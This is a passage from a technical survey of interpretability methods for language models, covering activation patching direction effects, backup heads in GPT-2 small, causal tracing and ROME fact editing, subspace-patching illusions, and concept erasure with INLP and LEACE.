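The result also depends on which run receives the patch. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Putting the corrupted value of name mover 9.9 into the intact run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Putting its intact value into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, almost nine times as much.

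The difference between these figures, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. The head matters less when other components can already supply the name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the rest of the network adds the two influences. They also found that it grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the original and patched values.

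The choice of corrupted prompt matters for the same reason. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the two patching directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51.

#### Removing a circuit or keeping only the circuit

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Mark Oskin found that zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when used to remove the components identified as responsible for a prediction. The results differed much more when Oskin kept those components and replaced everything else. The prediction then survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resample ablation.

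Zero ablation made the circuit look better because it also deleted the components that opposed the answer, which can leave the answer's logit higher than in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues report that Oskin measured 18 models and found a median of seven times as much logit contribution against the predicted token as for it. A circuit that reproduces an answer under zero ablation may therefore succeed partly because the components that normally oppose that answer are missing.

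### Silent is not the same as switched off

The dormant backup that Gong and colleagues constructed contributes nothing in the intact model, but this need not conflict with the idea that compensation is always present. An invented example with three components shows why.

| Contribution at dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −1.0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
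| Silent but coupled | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Switched on below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

An experimenter who tested only dose −1 would find a contribution of 2.0 in all three cases, even though the first two components respond linearly to the dose and only the third has a threshold.

Gong and colleagues' constructed backup belongs in the second row because it would respond to even the slightest weakening of the primary signal. It supplies (1 − q) times the answer, where q is that signal's strength, so it supplies 10% of the answer when q is 0.9 and half when q is 0.5. The backup is dormant at q = 1 in the sense that it contributes nothing, but its gain, the rate at which its contribution rises as q falls, is present all along.

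A component with a negative gain can still support the correct answer. One direction in Mistral had an own value of 0.302 and a gain of −0.083, so by the fitted line it supported the verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 at dose 0. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup that already contributes in the intact model and contributes slightly more as the dose falls.

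If compensation is proportional to the change in the primary signal, a researcher can find the compensating components by making small changes to that signal. Small changes would miss a component that responds only past a threshold.

#### Whether a straight line excludes a threshold

A component that stayed inactive until the signal was nearly gone would not produce the lines Ahmad and colleagues report, but those lines do not rule out thresholds in general. The two held-out doses lie between doses used in the fit, so any smooth curve would predict them reasonably well. A quadratic curve through the same three points cut the squared error by a factor of six, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut it by a factor of four, so the responses bend slightly. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test does not favour a line over other smooth shapes, but add that allowing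 for the bend barely changes the gain.

They measure E by comparing each prompt with its partner, which can also hide a threshold. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which the core neuron exceeds 4, and 0 otherwise. At dose +1, the core neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the later neuron outputs 2 and 0, a difference of 2. At +½, the core values are 5 and 3, and the difference is 1. At 0, −½ and −1, the differences are 0, −1 and −2. The differences form a straight line even though the later neuron has a sharp threshold. Averaging over hundreds of pairs can also smooth out thresholds if they lie at different doses for different prompts.

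Patrawala and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison. Without ablating anything, they calculated how a layer's output on ordinary text would respond to a tiny change in its input. For cases where the layer opposed the previous one, they looked at the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. Adding one unit along many of these directions would make the next layer subtract about one unit, and along others about half a unit. When they scaled the previous layer's contribution from zero to double, the opposition changed almost linearly.

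This is good evidence that neighbouring layers oppose each other before any ablation. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that never normally occurs, where other mechanisms may take over.

### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues also repeated the dose experiment on GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped and dosing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Of the ten other heads in the published circuit that come late enough in the network to respond, seven responded linearly, all with negative gains. The main fits took each partner prompt's value from an intact run, which avoids the problem with the threshold neuron above.

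Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured some of the same heads by patching each one before and after ablating all three name movers. A positive change means the head became more helpful, or less harmful, to the correct answer.

| Head | Gain in the dose experiment | Change in the head's effect after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.127 | +0.60 |
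| 10.2 (backup) | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 (backup) | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 (backup) | −0.018 | at most 0.02 either way |
| 10.6 (backup) | −0.012, not reliable | +0.10 |
| 10.1 (backup) | −0.004, not reliable | at most 0.02 either way |

The two experiments largely agree, although they used different replacement prompts. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has by far the largest gain and the largest change. Head 11.2 behaves like a counterweight, since it lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after the ablation. Head 10.2 is closer to the silent but coupled component, because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 hardly respond in either experiment, so they may be ordinary name movers that work in parallel with the main ones.

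Head 10.6 is the exception. Its effect grew by 0.10 when the name movers were removed, but the dose experiment showed no reliable gain. Either a threshold or the difference in prompts could explain this.

The tenth head, 11.10, did not respond linearly. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose decreased. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was reacting to head 10.7, which was also changing. When they gave 10.7 the dose too, the response of 11.10 became a straight line and its gain nearly quadrupled, from −0.07 to −0.27. A curve that looks like a component switching on can therefore come from changes in an intermediate component. However, they dosed 10.7 only after seeing the exception, and a similar search might straighten other curves by chance.

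The GPT-2 result is also somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the intact model's values, two of the heads no longer had a reliable gain. Another head now had a reliable gain, even though it comes before the name movers and so cannot respond to them.

### How far one task generalises

The four larger models all performed one task, with two possible answers, at a single token. A single dose can be defined when one or two neurons carry a strong signal, but writing a paragraph has no obvious opposite prompt, and its information may be spread over many components. Even in the true/false task, low doses applied to both core neurons together could produce a larger response than the sum of the responses to dosing each alone, which complicates the idea that each connection has a separate, fixed gain.

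The main counterweights were already present in the four models before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create them. Ahmad and colleagues also disrupted the verdict with a learned perturbation spread across many components. Of 31 directions that were inactive or opposed the verdict in the intact models, 15 came to support it on both kinds of statement, whether the models underwent the swap, the perturbation or both.

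They acknowledge that a component with almost no gain in the intact model that became active only after an ablation would contradict their account, and that their results don't rule out such a component elsewhere. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B would be good places to look for one, since they compensated fully in Gupta and colleagues' experiment without any contribution from the known counterweight heads. Gradually weakening the heads that retrieve the correct name would show whether the other components respond from the start or only once most of the signal is gone.

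## Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Most of the experiments so far remove something from a working model, whereas causal tracing damages the input until the model loses the answer, then restores one internal state at a time to see which states bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the method to find where GPT models hold facts, and used the results to choose which weights to edit. Other researchers have since questioned both steps, because a state that can restore an answer may not be the only place that holds it, and the intact model may not even use that state.

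### Three runs of one prompt

The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the residual stream vector at every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
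3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but replaces one later vector with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the model then runs without further interference.

The result for each token and layer is

Indirect effect = P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some state raised it to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability the noise had removed.

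Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model that Geva and colleagues later used for their knockouts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the one at the subject's last token ("le", if the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le") after layer 15, regained 8.7 of those points. Late-layer states at the last position also had large effects, as expected so close to the output.

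"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested MLPs and attention separately by restoring only one type of output at a time, across a window of neighbouring layers because a single layer contributes so little. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A second experiment restored the subject's vector while holding the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers no longer helped, while those from higher layers helped about as much as before. The middle MLPs therefore seem to turn an early representation of the subject into information the answer depends on.

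Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

The method's results depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly weaker noise, the model can recover the right answer without any restoration. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different forms of corruption can lead to different conclusions, and recommended replacing the subject's tokens with other real tokens instead of adding noise.

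### Restoring a state and removing it

A large indirect effect shows that a state can supply what is missing in that corrupted run. The run still contains the words "is in the city of", so the state only has to supply information about the subject. The state also contains everything that earlier components have added at its position. A peak at layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that layer 15 produced the information, or that removing the state from a clean run would delete the fact.

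The two-route example from the beginning shows how far restoration and removal can differ. Routes a and b each carry a 1 in the clean run and a 0 in the corrupted run. The output is either max(a, b), which is 1 if at least one route carries a 1, or min(a, b), which is 1 only if both do. With either function, the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Intervention | Output is max(a, b) | Output is min(a, b) |
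|---|---|---|
| Remove a from the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Remove b from the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Restore a in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Restore b in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |

Two routes can carry signals a and b to the same answer. If the answer depends on max(a, b), restoring either route recovers it and removing either one alone changes nothing, so only restoration shows that the routes matter. If the answer depends on min(a, b), only removal shows this, because losing either route is enough to lose the answer and restoring just one doesn't recover it.

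Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second pattern with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Removing the head's output breaks the circuit. Restoring only the head's output in a corrupted run doesn't recover "Prize", because the vector for "Peace" is still wrong. Restoring the neuron's output does, because it already combines both words.

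In the min(a, b) circuit, patching one route leaves the output unchanged even though that route carries half of the information needed for the answer. Introductions to patching still tend to overlook this possibility. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains interpretability methods to non-experts, describes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere.

Removal experiments test whether a fact depends on the states that tracing finds. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran both tracing and removal experiments on LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They zeroed the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The early-to-middle layers mattered most, as they had in tracing, and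 the two methods ranked the layers almost identically (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98). So these MLPs matter by either test, at least in blocks of ten and on average across facts, but the agreement doesn't extend to single layers. Zeroing ten MLPs may also do damage unrelated to the fact.

### Editing facts where tracing does not find them

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. When the matrix W receives a vector k that represents the Space Needle, it returns a vector v that contains what the model knows about it. ROME first searches for a new vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then makes a small change to W so that

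W′k = v*

while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This success seemed to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether editing works better, for a given fact, at the layers where tracing locates that fact. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

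Rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) reports essentially no relationship between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing a fact there. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing them at layer 6 still worked.

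These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with editing methods whose success varied more and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that has little practical use and closely resembles tracing.

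Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 6 can't show that the fact was there before. ROME optimises v* to produce the new answer, so the edit may write a signal strong enough to outweigh the old one. But Hase and colleagues acknowledge that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

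On one interpretation, tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows which weights can change the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the places where information takes effect during a run from the parameters it comes from.

#### Newer tests

Tracing results for a single fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one prompt, layer 12 for a second and layer 20 for a third. Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. For each model, *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the seven neighbouring layers with the largest combined indirect effect.

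This may be reasonable when the choice depends on averages. Park and Jo found that tracing effects peaked in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. In the diffusion models, editing also worked best at that token. Across LLaDA's layers, average tracing effect and average editing success rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, however, tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers without a matching decline in editing success. These findings are compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because Hase and colleagues compared individual facts and Park and Jo compared averages. Tracing can identify a generally good region to edit without showing where to edit a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits directly.

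Restoration was much less effective in the diffusion models. For facts to which the intact models gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, it recovered up to 76% of the lost probability in Llama 3 and up to 19% in LLaDA, a diffusion model. Park and Jo infer that LLaDA spreads recall over more layers and positions. If so, recall probably depends on several of those places working at once, as min(a, b) is high only when both inputs are high. If each place held a complete copy of the fact, restoring any one of them would have recovered the answer.

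None of these studies could check tracing against the true location of a fact, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores one. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. When they targeted those weights with a simple gradient-based method, it removed the details effectively and left them hard to recover. Accurate localisation can therefore help, even if tracing doesn't provide it. But the training confined these facts to known weights, and an ordinary model may hold the same fact in several places.

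### Can a patch open a path that the model does not use?

An experimenter can also patch a single direction within a component's activations, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, patching from input A into input B gives

patched activation = act(B) + [v · act(A) − v · act(B)] v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can change the answer through a path that is dormant in normal use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output, y. It has three hidden units:

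h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always 0, so it is dormant. The third copies the input to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching h₁ alone has no effect because it has no connection to the output, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. But patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ has activated h₂, so the output matches the input of 5 even though h₃, which normally carries that value, has not changed.

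Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names. This method trains the direction so that patching it has the desired effect. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. In the table, a decrease of 100% means the patch eliminated the correct name's average lead.

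| What they patched | Decrease in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

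Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, much like h₁ in the small network. The residual stream direction's effect hardly depends on such a part. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP result an illusion and the residual stream result faithful. They also found effective MLP directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that these directions are weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

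Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects explanations that everyone accepts. In the small network, h₃ plainly carries the input. But part of the h₃ direction also has no effect on the output, because a change in h₃ can cancel a change in h₂. If we remove that part and repeat the patch from 5 into 1, the output rises only to 1.8, so the proposed test would count h₃ as an illusion too. Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded this point, noting that rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction play the faithful role.

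Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They argue that patching has found nothing if it changes only 4.2% of the answers, and that a large percentage decrease in the logit difference can be trivial when the model had almost no preference to begin with. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a task, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if the answer rarely changes. Their argument is stronger here because the intact model clearly prefers the correct name.

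The two groups disagree less about the facts than about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result: the patch changed 70% of answers as intended in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also expect such directions to be common in MLPs that lie between two communicating components, but see them as real features of how the network represents information. For instance, an MLP might contain two directions whose opposite effects normally cancel, and the patch would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that every MLP in such a position contains a meaningful pair. On either view, a successful patch shows that a path can change the answer, but not that the path has any net effect in the intact model.

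This may also explain why ROME works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues show mathematically that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on one direction in an MLP. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two had very similar effects. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that never held the fact. The edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but this undermines using edits to confirm where a fact was stored. Wu and colleagues criticise a related experiment on facts because it trained each direction on a single pair of prompts, which makes overfitting more likely. Their criticism applies less to the comparison with ROME, since ROME edits one fact at a time by design.

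### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers met many of these problems long before language models existed. In the counterfactual theory of causation that David Lewis developed in the 1970s, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, then by this test the breaking depends on neither rock. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

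Overdetermination can occur without an exact max(a, b), as in Mueller's example of two neurons that both drive a third towards its upper limit. Suppose each adds 4 to the input of a logistic function, which levels off at 1. With both active, the output is 0.9997. Removing one lowers it only to 0.982, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. Restoring either one would then bring the output back to 0.982, so restoration is a better test than removal here.

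In pre-emption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw had no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of pre-emption and writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely.

Restoration can also miss a backup. If the main route silences the backup whenever both could supply the answer, the backup's activation is 0 in the clean run, and copying that 0 into a corrupted run restores nothing. The experimenter has to disable the main route first and then test the backup, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers.

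For such cases, Mueller recommends injecting a signal into the silent backup, which would reveal it. But the signal could also open a dormant path of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe. A positive result therefore shows what a component could do, and a further test is needed to show when it does so.

A related problem with tracing a circuit link by link is that a strong effect at each link doesn't guarantee a strong effect across the whole chain. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain and ducks. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Similarly, a head may strongly affect a neuron that strongly affects the answer, yet removing the head may barely change the answer, because the head also triggers something that cancels the neuron's effect.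 Mueller expects such chains to be common unless the middle link is a bottleneck, and asks whether these problems might partly explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing.

### Information that is present but unused

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared what probes can read from a model's internal states with what its output uses, in a task where the formula for the right answer is known. They trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

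⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. In base 16, for example, 255 consists of two digits that are both worth 15, so the answer is 15 for D = 0 or D = 1 and 0 for D = 2. The models averaged 99.83% on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests that a model might calculate Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes gave only limited evidence for this. At the token that contains D, they recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in N / Bᴰ, compared with 50% for a linear model given only the raw values of N, B and D. But the probes could also recover much of this information from the same networks before training, when the networks could not yet have learned to use it.

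Darade and Thorat then examined what the answer positions take from the D token. Preventing them from attending to it in layer 0 had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73.1%, and blocking all ten layers lowered it to 32.1%. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses, because few digit positions are possible for most numbers and bases. Blocking only layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. The connection matters, mostly in the early layers, but blocking it doesn't show what information it carries.

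To test whether the answer positions read N / Bᴰ from the D token, the researchers replaced what those positions read from it with the corresponding values from another problem, in every layer. If the answer positions were reading N / Bᴰ, a different N or B in the other problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. A probe can read N / Bᴰ from the D token, but the answer positions use only D from that token.

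N and B reach the answer positions by other routes. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. The circuits they found kept about 20% of the candidate connections and still scored 93.4%. In these circuits, N, B and D travel mostly separately and come together only at the answer positions.

The experiment patched the D token while the separate routes for N and B were intact. The results therefore show what the trained models normally use, but they don't rule out that the unused information at the D token could serve as a backup when the direct information about N or B is missing. Repeating the patches with those routes blocked would test this.

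## Erasing a concept from hidden states

Darade and Thorat's probes could read a quantity that the model did not use. Concept erasure tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers find the part of a hidden state that lets a classifier predict a concept, such as a word's part of speech, then remove that part and check whether the output changes. Others use the same technique for fairness, such as keeping a classifier from relying on a person's gender.

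Erasure may prevent one type of classifier from detecting a concept while leaving the concept available to the rest of the network. This problem is separate from the alternative routes that complicate any ablation.

### Removing one direction after another

A linear probe with a weight vector w of length one computes a score w · x from a hidden state x. Subtracting the part of x that lies along w gives

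x′ = x − (w · x) w

The score w · x′ is then zero for every input, so this probe no longer works, but another linear probe might still work. Suppose the average vectors of two classes differ by (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves a difference of (0, 4), which a newly trained probe can use.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the procedure. It trains a probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains, until the latest probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. This can take many rounds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which INLP had to remove 240 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to hide the distinction between 12 parts of speech, and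 those directions presumably carried much other information too.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how little an experimenter needs to remove. Let X be the hidden state and Z the class. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector:

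E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

Equal means are sufficient by Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always gives it does at least as well.

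For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The best constant gives each class i a probability equal to its overall frequency, pᵢ. If small changes to the weights cannot improve on it, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero:

E[(pᵢ − 1ᵢ) X] = pᵢ E[X] − pᵢ E[X | Z = i] = 0

Here 1ᵢ is 1 for members of class i and 0 for everything else. Dividing by pᵢ shows that the class mean equals the overall mean.

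Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between the hidden state and the class labels, so an eraser only has to remove the directions that covary with the labels. The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is now a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, and W⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covaries with the labels. LEACE centres and whitens the vector, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector. With two classes, this shifts each vector parallel to the line between the class means and moves both means to the overall mean. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance, of any linear map (with or without an added constant) that achieves linear guardedness.

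If a concept has k classes, their mean hidden states differ along at most k − 1 independent directions. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's hidden states. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class.

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly labelled women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose again to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE makes the average representation the same for women and men across all biographies but not within each profession, so a new classifier can still use gender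 differences among, say, nurses.

### A concept that linear erasure leaves untouched

A hidden state can still encode a concept even when its mean is the same for every value of that concept. For example, let a and b be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, let the hidden state be (a, b), and let the concept be their product. The mean hidden state is (0, 0) for both values of the concept, but multiplying a by b recovers the concept exactly.

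| a | b | Concept (ab) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two vectors in the positive class average to (0, 0), and so do the two in the negative class. The hidden state already linearly guards the concept, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a network with two hidden units recovers the concept perfectly:

ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1

If a and b are equal, one of the two units outputs 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both units output 0 and the result is −1. Any MLP layer in a transformer is large enough to do this.

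Even a linear rule can beat chance here if we measure accuracy instead of a convex loss. Guessing +1 only when a + b exceeds 1 gives the right answer in three of the four cases. Training a logistic regression would not produce this rule, because cross-entropy penalises its confident mistakes too heavily. A probe at chance after LEACE therefore confirms that the erasure worked as designed, but does not show that the model can no longer use the concept.

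### What later layers still receive

Belrose and colleagues motivate erasure with the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If a concept Z can affect the output only through H, then

I(output; Z) ≤ I(H; Z)

where I is mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. If H contains no information about the concept, no amount of further processing can restore it.

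In a transformer, however, H has to include the vectors at every position, because later layers receive all of them. If an experimenter erases a concept at one position, later attention layers can copy it back from others, including relay tokens. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited a language model's vectors only after its last layer, because later attention to unedited positions partly undoes earlier edits.

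Erasing the concept separately at every position may not be enough either, even if each erasure is perfect. Suppose the concept is the product ab, and one token's vector contains a while another's contains b. Neither vector alone carries any information about ab, so there is nothing to erase. An attention head can then bring a and b together, and the next MLP can compute their product. The inequality rules out recovery by later layers only if all the vectors together are independent of the concept.

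It also counts information in every form, whereas LEACE removes only what a linear predictor can use. If a and b are both present at one position, a later MLP can compute ab and add it to the residual stream as a separate direction that a linear probe can detect. This makes more of the information about the concept linearly readable without increasing the total amount.

### Amnesic probing in BERT

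Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer, where no later attention layer or MLP could restore it, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Deleting hundreds of directions could harm BERT's predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so as a control the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for masked words, which BERT must infer from context.

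| Property removed | Directions removed | Intact accuracy | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
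| End of a phrase | 52 | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Deleting grammatical relations did the most damage, but the random-deletion control did exactly as much, so the result doesn't show that they are the most important property. INLP had removed a nominal 820 directions from a space with only 768 dimensions, which left nothing in either case. The result for 12 parts of speech is much more informative, because random deletion lowered performance by 2.4 percentage points and targeted deletion lowered it by 23.7.

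The errors are also consistent with BERT losing part-of-speech information. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the erasure.

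A linear probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this property hardly affected word prediction. In a version of the experiment without masking, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09, though six properties are too few to estimate the relationship well. The phrase-boundary result still shows that a probe can detect a property that isn't needed for word prediction at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

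They also checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They gave the model the correct label for each word and retrained the final prediction step. With 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above its original level, but with grammatical relations it reached only 20.5%. The recovery for parts of speech is some evidence that INLP removed little else, but it is not conclusive, because knowing that the missing word is a determiner would help any model guess it.

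#### Recovery in later layers

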